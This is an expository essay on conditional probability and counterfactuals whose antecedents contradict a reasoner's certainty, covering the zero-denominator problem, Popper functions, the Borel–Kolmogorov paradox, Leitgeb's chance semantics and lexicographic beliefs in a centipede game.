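# Counterfactuals that contradict what a reasoner is certain of

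## What goes wrong when a supposition contradicts a certainty

A counterfactual is a conditional about what would be so if its antecedent (the "if" part) were true. The speaker usually believes the antecedent is false, as in "if it had rained, they would have called off the match". People use counterfactuals to assign blame, learn from mistakes and make plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) lists causation, knowledge, freedom and rational choice among the notions philosophers have tried to analyse using them. The standard tools for reasoning from a supposition work tolerably well when the reasoner merely doubts it, but much less well when the reasoner is certain it is false.

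A machine that has read the log may be certain that its designer switched it on, giving no weight to any other explanation. It can still ask what would have happened if the designer had not switched it on. An engineer investigating an accident might ask the same question and expect an answer such as "it would have stayed in its crate" or "the night shift would have started it anyway". But neither conditional probability nor the "if" of elementary logic gives the machine an answer it could use.

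### Two tools that fail

A credence is a degree of belief, measured as a probability between 0 and 1. The textbook rule for credence under a supposition is the ratio formula:

P(C given A) = P(A and C) / P(A), provided that P(A) is greater than 0.

In words: take all the credence that goes to A, and ask what share of it goes to cases where C holds too. Let A be "the designer did not switch the machine on" and C be "someone else switched it on". Then:

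- P(A) = 0, because the machine is certain that the designer did it.
- P(A and C) = 0, because "A and C" cannot be more probable than A.
- P(C given A) = 0/0, which has no value.

The result is the same for any other choice of C. Hájek (2003), in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, calls this the zero denominator problem. He points out that some of the missing values are hardly open to dispute. For example, the probability of A given A should be 1, but the formula does not give that value.

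One could extend the formula for conditional probability by stipulating that every statement has probability 1 given anything with probability 0. Morgan, in *Probability, Rational Belief, and Belief Change*, tests this rule on a coin toss. Most people assign probability 1/2 each to heads and tails, and 0 to the coin landing on its edge. If it did land on its edge, they would assign 1 to edge and 0 to both heads and tails. The rule instead assigns 1 to all three.

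Elementary logic has a similar defect. Its "if A then C" is the material conditional, which is false only when A is true and C is false.

| A | C | if A then C | if A then not C |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | false |
| true | false | false | true |
| false | true | true | true |
| false | false | true | true |

The machine is certain that one of the bottom two rows describes its situation, so "if the designer did not switch me on, someone else did" and "if the designer did not switch me on, nobody else did" are both true. Philosophers call a conditional vacuously true when it is true merely because its antecedent is false. W. V. Quine noted in 1950 that on this reading every counterfactual with a false antecedent is true, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* recounts.

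Adding A to the machine's beliefs and drawing conclusions also fails, because the beliefs already include not-A. A implies "A or C", which together with not-A implies C. The same two steps yield not-C or any other sentence, a result logicians call explosion.

### What did happen and what would have happened

Defenders of the material conditional rest part of their case on the distinction between indicative and counterfactual conditionals, which also applies to the machine example. The usual illustration is a pair of sentences from the philosopher Ernest Adams. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is an indicative conditional, about what is in fact the case, and anyone who knows that Kennedy was assassinated accepts it. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is a counterfactual, and anyone who thinks that Oswald acted alone rejects it. Similarly, the machine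 is running, so if the designer did not switch it on, somebody or something else did. But whether somebody else *would* have switched it on if the designer hadn't depends on who else was near the switch.

Certainty that the antecedent is false affects indicative conditionals differently from counterfactuals. "Bob never danced; if Bob danced, Leland danced" sounds wrong, while "Bob never danced; if he had danced, Leland would have danced" sounds fine. Frank Ramsey held that for someone certain of not-p, the question "if p, then q?" no longer means anything, except as a question about what follows from particular laws or hypotheses. A defender of the material conditional can use this to make a reply described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001): once we know that Harry didn't do it, we have no use for thoughts that begin "if Harry did it", so our intuitions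 can't count against calling them true. Paul Grice's defence, which *In Defence of the Material Conditional* (2026) recounts, is that such conditionals are literally true and that the norms of conversation make us reluctant to assert them. Even if these replies work for indicatives, they don't help with the machine's question, because people still use counterfactuals after ruling out the antecedent, and they accept some and reject others.

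People even attach numbers to such counterfactuals. Hájek (2014), in *Probabilities of counterfactuals and counterfactual probabilities*, describes someone who knows that a fair die lay untouched at noon. On Dorothy Edgington's account, which Hájek is examining, this person should still give 5/6 to "if someone had tossed it at noon, it would have landed higher than 1". The figure comes from the chances shortly before noon, when the die might still have been tossed. Hájek doubts that it is a real probability, since it does not guide betting in the usual way. A bet that is off unless the die is tossed is worth nothing to someone who knows that it wasn't. The machine has a further difficulty. If it has been certain of its origin for as long as it has run, it has no earlier, uncertain opinion to go back to, so it would have to estimate the chances as they stood before it ran.

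Most philosophers start from a different account, developed by Robert Stalnaker (1968) and David Lewis (1973). It uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have been. In Stalnaker's first statement of the account, quoted by Zucchi in *Language and logic*, we consider a world where A is true and which otherwise differs minimally from the actual one. The counterfactual "if A were true, C would be true" is true if C is true in that world. Arregui (2025), in *Counterfactuals*, starts from Lewis's opening example, that if kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over. We picture tailless kangaroos in a world as much like ours as their lack of tails permits, which rules out worlds where they walk on crutches.

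Lewis arranged the worlds in rings around the actual one, the more similar ones nearer the centre. "If A were so, C would be so" is then true in either of two cases:

- some accessible world with A and C is closer than every accessible world with A and not C, or
- no accessible world has A in it at all.

"Accessible" means possible in whatever sense is relevant. The rings explain why adding to the antecedent can change whether a counterfactual is true. If I had struck this match, it would have lit, but if I had struck it in a room without oxygen, it wouldn't have, because we have to consider a ring further out for that supposition.

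This is progress for the machine. The nearest worlds in which the designer leaves the switch alone are presumably just like ours until a moment before, and the answer depends on what the colleagues do in those worlds. The machine's certainty does not interfere, because closeness is a relation between worlds and does not depend on the machine's credences. But the clause about inaccessible antecedents still makes the counterfactual vacuously true wherever A is impossible. Someone also has to supply the closeness ordering. Quine observed that if Caesar had been in charge in the Korean War, we could say either that he would have used the atom bomb or that he would have used catapults, depending on what we hold fixed. Nelson Goodman had shown in 1947 how hard it is to say what to hold fixed. The match did not light, but we must drop that fact when we suppose that I struck it. We want to keep only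 the facts that would still have been true if I had struck it, and that condition is itself a counterfactual.

### Three sorts of zero

So far, "certain that A is false" has meant P(A) = 0. An event with probability zero is called a null event, whether or not it is possible, and the term covers at least three different situations.

In one example, an infinitely fine dart is thrown at the line from 0 to 1, with no part of the line favoured. It must land on some exact point, yet each point has probability 0. The point 1/4 therefore has probability 0, though nobody has ruled it out in the ordinary sense. Hájek asks for the probability that the dart landed on 1/4, given that it landed on either 1/4 or 3/4. The answer is surely a half, but the ratio formula gives 0/0.

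A contingent fact held with probability 1 raises a different problem from the dart. Suppose someone gives probability 1/2 to a die's landing odd, learns that it did land odd, and from then on gives probability 0 to its having landed even. With the dart, one may hope to recover an answer by taking smaller and smaller intervals around each point. The die has only six faces, so there are no such intervals around an even face and, as Hájek notes, taking limits does not help. The machine's certainty about its designer is like the certainty about the die.

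Some suppositions could not have been true under any circumstances, such as that 91 is prime (it is 7 times 13). A counterfactual with such an antecedent is called a counterpossible, and on the closest-world account all counterpossibles are true.

An ordinary credence function assigns 0 to the point 1/4, the even face and the prime 91. Morgan objects that the function therefore doesn't distinguish a statement one takes to be false from a contradiction. A method that treats them differently must use more than unconditional credences. In *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, Easwaran (2014) supplements the credences with a set of possibilities that the agent has not ruled out. This set includes the point 1/4, even though its credence is 0, but not the even face, which the agent has ruled out.

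### Why certainty is permanent

Perhaps the machine should simply revise its opinion when it needs to. The standard rule for changing credences, Bayesian updating, does not allow this. On learning evidence E, the reasoner replaces its credence in each hypothesis H with its old credence in H given E. Suppose that P(H) = 0 and P(E) is positive. Pruss (2021) sets out what follows:

P(H given E) = P(H and E) / P(E) ≤ P(H) / P(E) = 0.

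No evidence with positive probability can move H. Evidence with probability zero might, but for that the ratio is undefined.

Conditioning also produces certainties that it cannot undo. In another of Morgan's examples, an agent gives a coin credence n of showing heads and 1 − n of showing tails, then accepts that it shows heads, so the credences become 1 and 0. Conditioning on heads again changes nothing, and the rule does not allow conditioning on tails. If the agent misread the coin, no series of updates will raise the credence in tails above 0. So the machine need not have started out dogmatic, because updating on one log entry is enough to make it certain.

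### Never say never

The obvious advice is to give credence 0 only to what is impossible and credence 1 only to what is necessary. Philosophers call this requirement regularity, and statisticians know it as Cromwell's rule, a name Dennis Lindley took from Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it might be mistaken. Lewis argued for regularity in 1980 on the grounds that, without it, some updates are undefined and an agent will refuse to believe some things whatever the evidence.

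Regularity, the requirement that every possibility get a probability above 0, is good advice as a habit of mind, but it has several problems as a solution. One is that it conflicts with Bayesian updating, which assigns probability 1 to whatever the agent learns. Hájek concludes that a strict believer in regularity must call all such updating irrational.

It also cannot be met in a continuum with ordinary probabilities. At most two mutually exclusive propositions can have probability 1/2 or more, at most three can have 1/3 or more, and so on, so only countably many can have positive probability. But the dart could land on uncountably many points. Lewis and Brian Skyrms proposed giving the remaining points infinitesimal credences, which are positive but smaller than every ordinary positive number. *Probability, Regularity, and Cardinality* (2022) contains a proof that on a large enough domain,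 even infinitesimals cannot give every possibility positive credence. Easwaran adds that infinitesimals do not remove the stubbornness, because a hypothesis with infinitesimal credence can become credible only on evidence that also had infinitesimal credence.

For the machine, though, the main problem is that a positive credence gives an answer to the wrong question. Suppose it assigns one chance in a billion to the designer not having switched it on. The machine is about as sure that it is running as it is of anything, so nearly all of that billionth goes to possibilities in which somebody else pressed the switch, and the ratio formula returns something close to 1 for "someone else did it". That is right for the indicative, but the answer to the counterfactual may still be that the machine would have stayed in its crate. Tiny probabilities also don't help an agent that knows its own choice,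 as the case of the five and ten dollars will show. Nor does regularity help with the supposition that 91 is prime, since it permits credence 0 in impossibilities.

Hájek and Easwaran would instead stop using the ratio formula to define conditional probability. One replacement is a Popper function, which takes conditional probability as basic and so can assign probabilities conditional on events of probability zero. Popper functions are discussed in the case of the great circle. But Myrvold (2014), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, concludes that probabilities conditional on zero-probability propositions are mostly more trouble than they are worth.

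### Suppositions in decisions

They are harder to do without when someone has to choose. To compare acts, an agent asks what would come of each, including the ones it will not perform. Decision theory scores an act A by its expected utility, the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities:

EU(A) = the sum, over the possible states S, of P(S if A) × U(A and S).

Here U measures how good an outcome is. The two standard theories differ over how to interpret the "if". Evidential decision theory conditions on the act and uses P(S given A). Causal decision theory supposes that the agent brings the act about. The version from Stalnaker and from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, uses the probability of the counterfactual "if A were done, S would obtain".

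Evidential and causal decision theory lead to different choices in Newcomb's problem. An agent can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right nine times in ten and utility is measured in dollars, conditioning on the act gives an expected value of $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both. Causal theorists answer that the choice cannot change a prediction already made. If q is the probability that the million is there, they value one box at q × $1,000,000 and both boxes at $1,000 more, whatever q is.

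Certainty causes problems for both the evidential and the causal formula. If an agent is sure that it will not take one box, then P(A) = 0 for that act and the evidential formula is undefined. Several philosophers, including Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn, hold that a deliberating agent should not assign probabilities to its own options at all, and Hájek cites them as further support for his case against the ratio formula. The causal formula still works for an act that is merely certain not to happen, provided that something settles the counterfactuals. It fails for an impossible act, because every counterfactual about such an act is vacuously true. Every state then gets probability 1, and the formula adds up the values of all the outcomes instead of averaging them.

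### Four tests of a usable answer

The cases that follow try other methods on questions like the machine's. A method succeeds if its answer is usable. This is a weaker standard than being correct, since a method given false information about the world can still meet it. An answer is usable if it passes four tests.

1. It is defined. The method returns a verdict or a number for the supposition at hand, which the ratio formula does not do when P(A) = 0.
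2. It tells antecedents apart. Different suppositions can lead to different conclusions, and no supposition leads to everything. The material conditional fails here, as does the rule that gives every statement probability 1 after a null event.
3. It follows from stated inputs, so that another person with the same inputs would reach the same answer. An appeal to the "closest" world fails if nobody has written down what makes one world closer than another.
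4. It does not presuppose what the question asks. Goodman's difficulty with the match is a failure of this kind. So is an ordering of worlds that someone adjusts until the machine stays in its crate, and then cites as the reason why it would have stayed there.

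## A point on a great circle: conditioning on an event of probability zero

Someone picks a point at random from the surface of a globe, with regions of equal area equally likely to contain it. A friend then reports that the point lies on the circle that runs through Greenwich and both poles. This is a great circle, which means it cuts the sphere in half, as the equator does. What is the probability that the point is within 30 degrees of the equator?

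A circle has no width, so it covers none of the surface and has probability 0. The ratio formula therefore gives 0/0. The natural repair is to apply the formula to a thin region with positive area around the circle, then let the region shrink to the circle. But at least two natural choices of region give different answers.

One is a wedge, made up of all the points whose longitude is within some small angle of the Greenwich meridian or of the meridian opposite. Like a segment of an orange, it is widest at the equator and narrows to nothing at the poles. Its width at latitude φ is proportional to cos φ, so the share of its area within 30 degrees of the equator is:

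(sin 30° − sin(−30°)) / (sin 90° − sin(−90°)) = 1/2.

The size of the small angle cancels out, so the answer is still 1/2 in the limit.

The other region is a band containing all the points within some small distance of the circle, measured along the surface. The band is equally wide all the way round, so in the limit as it narrows, equal arcs of the circle get equal probability. Two 60-degree arcs of the circle lie within 30 degrees of the equator, so the probability that the point is on one of them is 120/360 = 1/3.

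This is the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox, named after Émile Borel and Andrey Kolmogorov. Symmetry seems to favour 1/3, since tipping the globe should make no difference. But if 1/3 is right for the Greenwich circle, it is right for every other circle through the poles. The zone within 30 degrees of the equator covers half the globe, so we initially give it probability 1/2. We would then know in advance that learning which of these circles the point was on would lower this probability to 1/3, whichever circle it was. Using the wedges avoids that oddity but treats a meridian differently from the equator.

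The paradox also arises without spheres. *A resolution of the Borel–Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle* (Trésor and Lukashchuk, 2025) opens with two independent quantities, X₁ and X₂, each following the standard bell curve, and asks how X₁ is distributed given that the two are equal. The most likely value of X₁ is 0 if we condition on their difference being 0, but the density at 0 is zero if we condition on their ratio being 1. The reason is much the same as before. For a ratio close to 1, small values must be much closer together than large ones, so the region around the line X₁ = X₂ narrows to nothing at the origin.

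### Kolmogorov's answer

Kolmogorov held that a question about the circle alone has no answer. Saad (2026), in *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs*, quotes him as calling conditional probability on an isolated hypothesis of probability zero "inadmissible". In Kolmogorov's theory, we condition on a whole partition, which is a division of the possibilities into cells, exactly one of which contains the truth. The circles through the poles form one partition of the globe if we leave out the poles.

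To define the conditional probability of an event B given each cell, we assign a number f to each cell so that, for every measurable set E made up of whole cells, the integral of f over E equals P(B and E). These sets form a sigma-algebra, a family of events closed under complements and countable unions, and textbooks usually define conditional probability relative to the sigma-algebra. If the numbers for all events B form a probability distribution for almost every cell, the result is a regular conditional probability.

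Let B be the zone within 30 degrees of the equator. Every range of longitudes has half its area in B, so f, the conditional probability of B, must be 1/2 on almost every circle through the poles. If we instead divide the globe into circles parallel to the Greenwich circle, the natural value for the Greenwich circle is 1/3. Each value is correct for its own partition.

*A note on conditional densities, Bayes' rule, and recent criticisms* (Yan, Mills and colleagues, 2026) uses this to defend everyday statistics. A statistician who observes that a continuous quantity Y equals 3 conditions on the variable Y, not on the isolated event "Y = 3", which has probability 0. Conditioning on the variable gives a distribution for every value Y might take, and the statistician uses the one for 3. Averaging these distributions over the values of Y recovers ordinary probabilities, whereas a distribution conditional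 on one isolated event of probability 0 has nothing to be averaged with.

But the theory does not fix the number for any particular cell of probability zero. In an example from Yan and colleagues, Y is the wait for a bus and the rate at which buses come is unknown. They replace the distribution of the rate given Y = 42 with an arbitrary one and leave the others unchanged. The new family is as valid as the old, because a change at a single value affects no integral. We could likewise put 0.9 on the Greenwich circle and 1/2 on all the others. Statisticians sensibly avoid such choices by taking the version that varies continuously, but the definition doesn't require it.

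Philosophers disagree about how worrying the dependence on a partition is. In *Partition-Sensitivity for Conditional Probabilities*, Easwaran contrasts Kolmogorov's approach with a rival family, associated with Karl Popper, Bruno de Finetti and Lester Dubins, which assigns a conditional probability to every pair of events and needs no partition. He argues that the dependence is harmless because every context in which we use conditional probability comes with a natural partition. In his handbook chapter, *Conditional Probabilities*, the partition is the range of possible observations for someone updating on evidence, the range of rival hypotheses for someone testing hypotheses, and the range of acts for someone making a decision.

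This is convincing for the globe. If the friend read the point's longitude off an instrument, the circles through the poles are the right partition. It doesn't help the machine that is certain its designer switched it on. The natural partition for that case has two cells, "the designer did it" and "the designer did not". The averaging condition for the second cell is 0 = f × 0, which any value of f satisfies, and there are no neighbouring cells from which to extend f continuously.

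### Conditional probability without the ratio

A Popper function takes the probability of one event given another as its starting point. In the version that Leitgeb (2012), in *A Probabilistic Semantics for Counterfactuals. Part A*, uses, events are sets of possible worlds, and P must satisfy five axioms:

1. P(Y given X) is a number from 0 to 1 for every pair of events X and Y, including those where X is null.
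2. P(X given X) = 1.
3. Unless P(not-X given X) = 1, the probabilities given X obey the ordinary rules. They add up to 1, and the probability of either of two incompatible events is the sum of their probabilities.
4. P(X and Y given Z) = P(X given Z) × P(Y given X and Z).
5. If P(X given Y) and P(Y given X) are both 1, then X and Y are interchangeable as suppositions: P(Z given X) = P(Z given Y) for every Z.

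The unconditional probability of X is its probability given the event that contains every world. If we take that event as Z, the fourth axiom becomes P(X and Y) = P(X) × P(Y given X). If P(X) is positive, we can divide by it to recover the ratio formula. If P(X) = 0, the equation becomes 0 = 0 × P(Y given X), which doesn't determine P(Y given X), but by the first axiom P(Y given X) still has a value.

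Suppose the designer switched the machine on, a colleague did, or nobody did. The following table shows part of a Popper function that assigns probability 1 to the designer having done it.

| Supposition | Designer | Colleague | Nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| not the designer | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| a colleague | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| nobody | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a contradiction | 1 | 1 | 1 |

"Not the designer" has probability 0, yet the probability of "nobody" given that supposition is 0.7. The table has two tiers. The upper tier puts all the probability on the designer, and the lower tier divides it into 0.3 and 0.7. The table is therefore a small lexicographic system. Brickhill and Horsten (2018) prove this equivalence more generally in *Popper Functions, Lexicographical Probability, and Non-Archimedean Probability*, and it matters for the case of the opponent's unexpected move.

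The last row shows what philosophers call an abnormal event, an event X for which P(not-X given X) = 1. Everything has probability 1 given an abnormal event. This follows from the fourth axiom, by which the probability of the contradiction "X and not-X" given X is P(X given X) × P(not-X given X) = 1 × 1 = 1. For any Y, this contradiction is equivalent to "Y and a contradiction", so its probability given X is also P(Y given X) times a number no greater than 1. Since this product is 1, P(Y given X) must be 1.

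The contradictory event has to be abnormal. If it weren't, the third axiom would give it probability 0 given itself, and the second would give it probability 1. No other event has to be abnormal, so a Popper function can distinguish a contingent falsehood from an impossibility even when both have probability 0. But it can't distinguish one impossibility from another when events are sets of possible worlds. Neither "91 is prime" nor "Hobbes squared the circle" is true in any world, so both are the empty set, and every event has probability 1 given either.

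### What the axioms leave open

We could replace 0.3 and 0.7 in the table with 0.99 and 0.01, or any other pair that adds up to 1, and the axioms would still hold. As Leitgeb points out, even an event with unconditional probability 1 can have any probability given a null event that is not abnormal.

The axioms also don't settle which kind of "if" the numbers represent. One Popper function assigns probability 1 to "colleague", as the indicative requires, and another assigns most of the probability to "nobody", as the counterfactual may. A third treats every null event as abnormal, the rule Morgan rejected in the coin case.

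On the globe, the axioms allow either 1/2 or 1/3 for the Greenwich circle. They also allow 1/3 for every circle through the poles at once, although the zone has probability 1/2, because they require probabilities to average out only over finitely many cells. Brickhill and Horsten mention a related worry, that the probabilities of infinite sets might not depend on the points that make them up. They answer it by showing that each Popper function is infinitesimally close to a function that gives every possibility some positive probability. This is some reassurance that Popper functions are a kind of probability, but we cannot use it to choose among them.

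Popper functions therefore pass the first test of a usable answer, which is that it is defined. They can also pass the second, which is that it distinguishes between antecedents, as long as those antecedents are possible. The third test, that the answer follows from stated inputs, is harder to pass. We can write down the whole table, but then the 0.7 is both the input and the answer, and the method fails the fourth test because it presupposes what we asked.

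### Is conditional probability basic?

Hájek gives a philosophical argument for starting with conditional probability. People spoke of how likely one thing was given another long before the ratio formula existed. Textbooks often call the formula a definition, but it analyzes this familiar idea rather than introducing a new symbol, so it can be wrong.

He supports this with a result he calls the Four Horn theorem. If there are uncountably many possibilities, any assignment of unconditional probabilities has uncountably many trouble spots, which are genuine possibilities whose probability is 0, infinitesimal, vague or undefined. For example, some sets of points on a line are so irregular that no uniform distribution can assign them a probability. If a dart lands on the line, the probability that it landed in such a set is undefined, so the ratio formula can't be applied. Yet the probability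 that it landed in the set, given that it landed in the set, should surely be 1.

Hájek keeps the ratio formula as a constraint. When both unconditional probabilities are sharp and P(A) isn't zero, the conditional probability must equal their ratio. The formula constrains Popper functions in the same way.

Some philosophers give a different argument for the same conclusion. They say that every probability is relative to some background and so is really conditional. Easwaran replies that, on most interpretations of probability, the background is not an event that one could condition on. He makes an exception for actual frequencies, because a proportion is always a proportion of some class.

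Hájek's examples make a strong case against treating the ratio formula as the whole meaning of conditional probability. They are less convincing as an argument that conditional probability is a function of just two events. The probability of A given A has an obvious value whatever A is, but the probability of the zone given the Greenwich circle doesn't. A follower of Kolmogorov can accept that the ratio formula is not a definition and still insist that we specify a partition.

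### Counterfactuals as high conditional chances

Leitgeb uses Popper functions to define when a counterfactual is true. Each possible world has its own Popper function, which gives the objective chances in that world rather than anyone's credences. "If A were so, B would be so" is true in a world if the chance of B given A there is 1. He also allows a looser reading, on which the chance need only be close to 1.

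Leitgeb needs Popper functions because chances change with time. If two equally good players did not play darts yesterday, the chance today that they played yesterday is 0. Leitgeb holds that the chance that a particular player won, given that they played, is still about 1/2. Dorothy Edgington disagrees. She holds that there is an objective chance of B given A only if A now has a chance above zero. Leitgeb suspects that she assumes the ratio formula, and he sees no reason why a conditional chance about yesterday's game should be less objective than one about tomorrow's.

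The account is also relevant to Hájek's doubt about bets on the untossed die. Leitgeb distinguishes two bets on "if Ernest struck the match, it would light". The first is called off unless Ernest strikes the match. The second is a bet that the match has a very high chance of lighting given that he strikes it, and we could settle that by examining the match even if he never strikes it.

The logic that results is close to Lewis's. "If you had walked on the ice, it would have broken" can be true while "if you had walked on the ice leaning on the arm of someone on the shore, it would have broken" is false, because leaning on someone may be a very improbable way of walking on the ice. Leitgeb proves that his semantics matches a system that Lewis called V. Lewis's preferred logic adds two principles to V, known as the centering axioms:

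- Weak centering: if "if A were so, B would be so" is true, then it is not the case that A is true and B false.
- Strong centering: if A and B are both true, then "if A were so, B would be so" is true.

Strong and weak centering both fail on Leitgeb's account. Suppose a fair coin is tossed and lands heads, and we use the chances from just before the toss. "If someone tossed it, it would land heads" is false because the chance of heads was only 1/2, even though someone did toss it and it did land heads. This violates strong centering. Weak centering fails in the case of the infinitely fine dart, which has chance 1 of missing the exact point 1/4. If someone throws the dart and it hits that point, "if someone threw the dart, it would miss 1/4" is still true by Leitgeb's rule.

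Leitgeb (2012), in *A Probabilistic Semantics for Counterfactuals. Part B*, explains that the axioms fail because they connect chances with what actually happens, and no law of logic guarantees such a connection. He is content to lose strong centering, which other philosophers had already questioned. In an example he takes from Stephen Yablo, Alice and Bill both went to a party, but "He would be there if she was" seems to add something to that fact.

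Losing weak centering is more serious, because we can then no longer infer B from A and "if A were so, B would be so". Leitgeb shows that requiring every world to assign itself a positive chance restores weak centering, and that requiring every world to assign itself chance 1 restores both axioms. But he finds even the weaker requirement artificial, because he doesn't think a conditional chance of 1 should logically exclude bad luck.

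This problem doesn't arise for the machine, because its question is about the past. Past events have chance 1 if they happened and 0 if they did not, and Leitgeb shows that both centering axioms hold whenever the antecedent and the consequent are about events before the time at which we evaluate the chances. The machine still has the difficulty of finding out what the conditional chances are. Leitgeb acknowledges that the axioms leave them "heavily underdetermined", and he leaves the rest to a theory of chance.

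### Adding a distance or an observation

In recent work, Trésor and Lukashchuk make the missing input explicit, at least for the globe. They add a metric, which is a rule for measuring the distance between any two possibilities. They then choose the distribution that departs least from the original while keeping the average squared distance from the circle below some limit. This amounts to multiplying the original probability density at each point by exp(−a × d²), where d is the point's distance from the circle, and rescaling so that the total is 1. As the limit shrinks, a grows and the probability gathers on the circle.

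If d is distance along the surface, the final distribution is uniform and the zone has probability 1/3. If d is distance on a flat chart with longitude and latitude as its axes, the zone has probability 1/2. Each metric gives at most one answer, and a modeller has to state the metric before starting.

They also show by simulation that the choice of metric can be right or wrong. They generated random orientations of a rigid body and selected those with a particular compass heading, using either an instrument that measured angles in space or one that read the heading off a dial. Two analysts who assumed different metrics then estimated the body's tilt in 2,000 trials at each noise level. Only the analyst whose metric matched the instrument produced 90 per cent intervals that contained the true tilt about 90 per cent of the time. The mismatch mattered little when the noise was small and more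 as it grew.

Saad works on probabilistic programs, which draw random values and then condition on observations. Many programming languages handle continuous observations by weighting each run of the program by a probability density, but this can give badly wrong results. In one of his examples, a program tosses a fair coin. On tails it draws Z uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1, and on heads it sets Z to exactly 0 or exactly 1, with equal probability. If Z is exactly 1, the coin landed heads with probability 1. The weighting rule gives heads a probability of 1/3, because it treats a density and a probability as the same kind of quantity.

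Saad isn't satisfied with shrinking regions either. If we define each event's probability given the circle as a limit over such regions, the circle has probability 0 given itself, because it has no area and so has zero probability given any region around it. Trésor and Lukashchuk avoid this result by taking the limit of the whole distribution rather than of each event's probability separately.

Saad's own proposal follows Kolmogorov. The programmer must specify one observation map, a fixed rule that assigns an observation to each possible run, and the language conditions on its output. On the globe, if the output is the circle through the poles that contains the point, the answer is 1/2. If the output is the point's distance from the Greenwich circle, the answer is 1/3. The guarantee covers almost every observation the program could produce, but not any single observation of probability zero.

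Neither method can fill in the machine's table. Trésor and Lukashchuk require that every neighbourhood of every point in the conditioning set have positive probability. The Greenwich circle meets this condition, but the machine assigns probability zero to every possibility in which the designer left the switch alone, and multiplying zero by exp(−a × d²) gives zero. Saad's observation maps don't help either, since he accepts that conditioning on an outcome of probability zero is undefined for discrete variables. To put 0.7 under "nobody", the machine would need different information, such as how often the night shift starts machines that the designer has left off.

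## An opponent who makes the move that was certain not to come

In a short game, player 1 moves first and can either pass or take, which ends the game. If he passes, player 2 has the same choice. If she also passes, player 1 chooses once more, and the game ends whichever he chooses.

| How the game goes | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 takes at once | 1 | 0 |
| Player 1 passes, player 2 takes | 0 | 2 |
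| Both pass, player 1 takes | 3 | 1 |
| Both pass, player 1 passes again | 2 | 4 |

This is a small centipede game, a kind that Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1981. Both players know the payoffs, and each cares only about his or her own. Game theorists usually solve such games by backward induction, which starts at the end:

1. At the last move, player 1 gets 3 by taking and 2 by passing, so he takes.
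2. Player 2 therefore expects 1 if she passes and 2 if she takes, so she takes.
3. Player 1 therefore expects 0 if he passes and 1 if he takes, so he takes at once.

Suppose player 2 has worked this out and gives probability 1 to player 1's taking at once. Then he passes. She has to choose at a node (a point where someone moves) that she was certain play would never reach. Let q be the probability that he will pass again. Taking gives her 2, and passing gives her on average:

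4 × q + 1 × (1 − q) = 1 + 3q.

So passing is better if q is more than 1/3. The ratio formula gives no value for q, because she had assigned probability 0 to his passing at all.

Step 1 suggests that q is 0. But step 1 relies on the same view of player 1 that led her to expect him to take at once, and he has just passed. He may be careless, or he may hope she will pass. The value of q matters even if nobody is ever surprised, because player 1's first move depends on what he thinks she would do if he passed. If he expects her to pass too, he should pass and collect 3.

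### Three ways to write down the missing belief

Player 1 has three plans: take at once, pass then take, and pass twice. Player 2 needs to put all the probability on the first plan and still have beliefs about the other two.

A lexicographic probability system is an ordered list of probability measures in which earlier measures take priority. The later ones matter only where the earlier ones give an event probability zero or leave two options tied. Halpern (2018), in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, compares it to a sequence of hypotheses about how the world works. When evidence refutes the first hypothesis, the reasoner turns to the second. Player 2's list might be:

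| | Take at once | Pass then take | Pass twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First measure | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second measure | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

To condition on his having passed, she discards every measure that gives this event probability 0, then applies the ratio formula to each remaining measure. She therefore discards the first measure. The second already gives his passing probability 1, so its figures don't change and q = 1/4. Passing is then worth 1.75, so she takes. If the second measure had been split evenly, passing would have been worth 2.5 and she would have passed.

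A conditional probability system has a probability measure for each event in a fixed collection. In a game, these events are usually the pieces of evidence that a player might receive. Each measure must give probability 1 to its own event, and the measures must obey the chain rule, which is the fourth Popper axiom applied to nested events.

Player 2 needs one probability measure for the start of the game and another for her node, which she switches to when Player 1 passes. Let q be the probability that the second measure gives to his passing again. By the chain rule, the probability of his passing twice is q times the probability of his passing at first. At the start, she gives both of these events probability 0, so the rule doesn't constrain q. De Vito (2025), in *Prudent Rationalizability and the Best Rationalization Principle*, describes this switch as revising a belief rather than updating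 it. Popper functions, by contrast, cover every event, including those that no player could observe.

The third method uses nonstandard probabilities, which can be infinitesimal. If ε is an infinitesimal, player 2 could give 1 − ε to taking at once, 3ε/4 to passing then taking, and ε/4 to passing twice. The ratio formula now works, since q = (ε/4)/ε = 1/4. She could also treat passing twice as far less likely than passing once, with probabilities 1 − ε − ε², ε and ε². Then:

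q = ε² / (ε + ε²) = ε / (1 + ε).

This is itself infinitesimal. The nearest ordinary number, which mathematicians call its standard part, is 0, and she takes.

### When the three methods agree

The three methods all gave 1/4 because we put 1/4 into each. Several theorems establish how far the agreement extends. The table uses two technical conditions. Countable additivity means that, for any infinite list of mutually incompatible events, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. Perfect recall means that players never forget what they have done or learned.

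| Result | What it compares | Conditions | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond (1994) | Conditional systems and lexicographic lists whose measures don't overlap | Finitely many possibilities; every non-empty event may be conditioned on | They match one to one |
| Spohn (1986) | Popper functions and lexicographic lists in which earlier measures give 0 to the regions where later ones put their probability | Countable additivity; any number of possibilities | They match one to one |
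| Halpern | Conditional systems over one player's evidence in a game, and the same lists | Countable additivity; perfect recall | Every conditional system comes from at least one list |
| Halpern | Lexicographic lists and nonstandard probabilities | Finitely many possibilities | They match one to one, if we count systems that rank all bets alike as the same |
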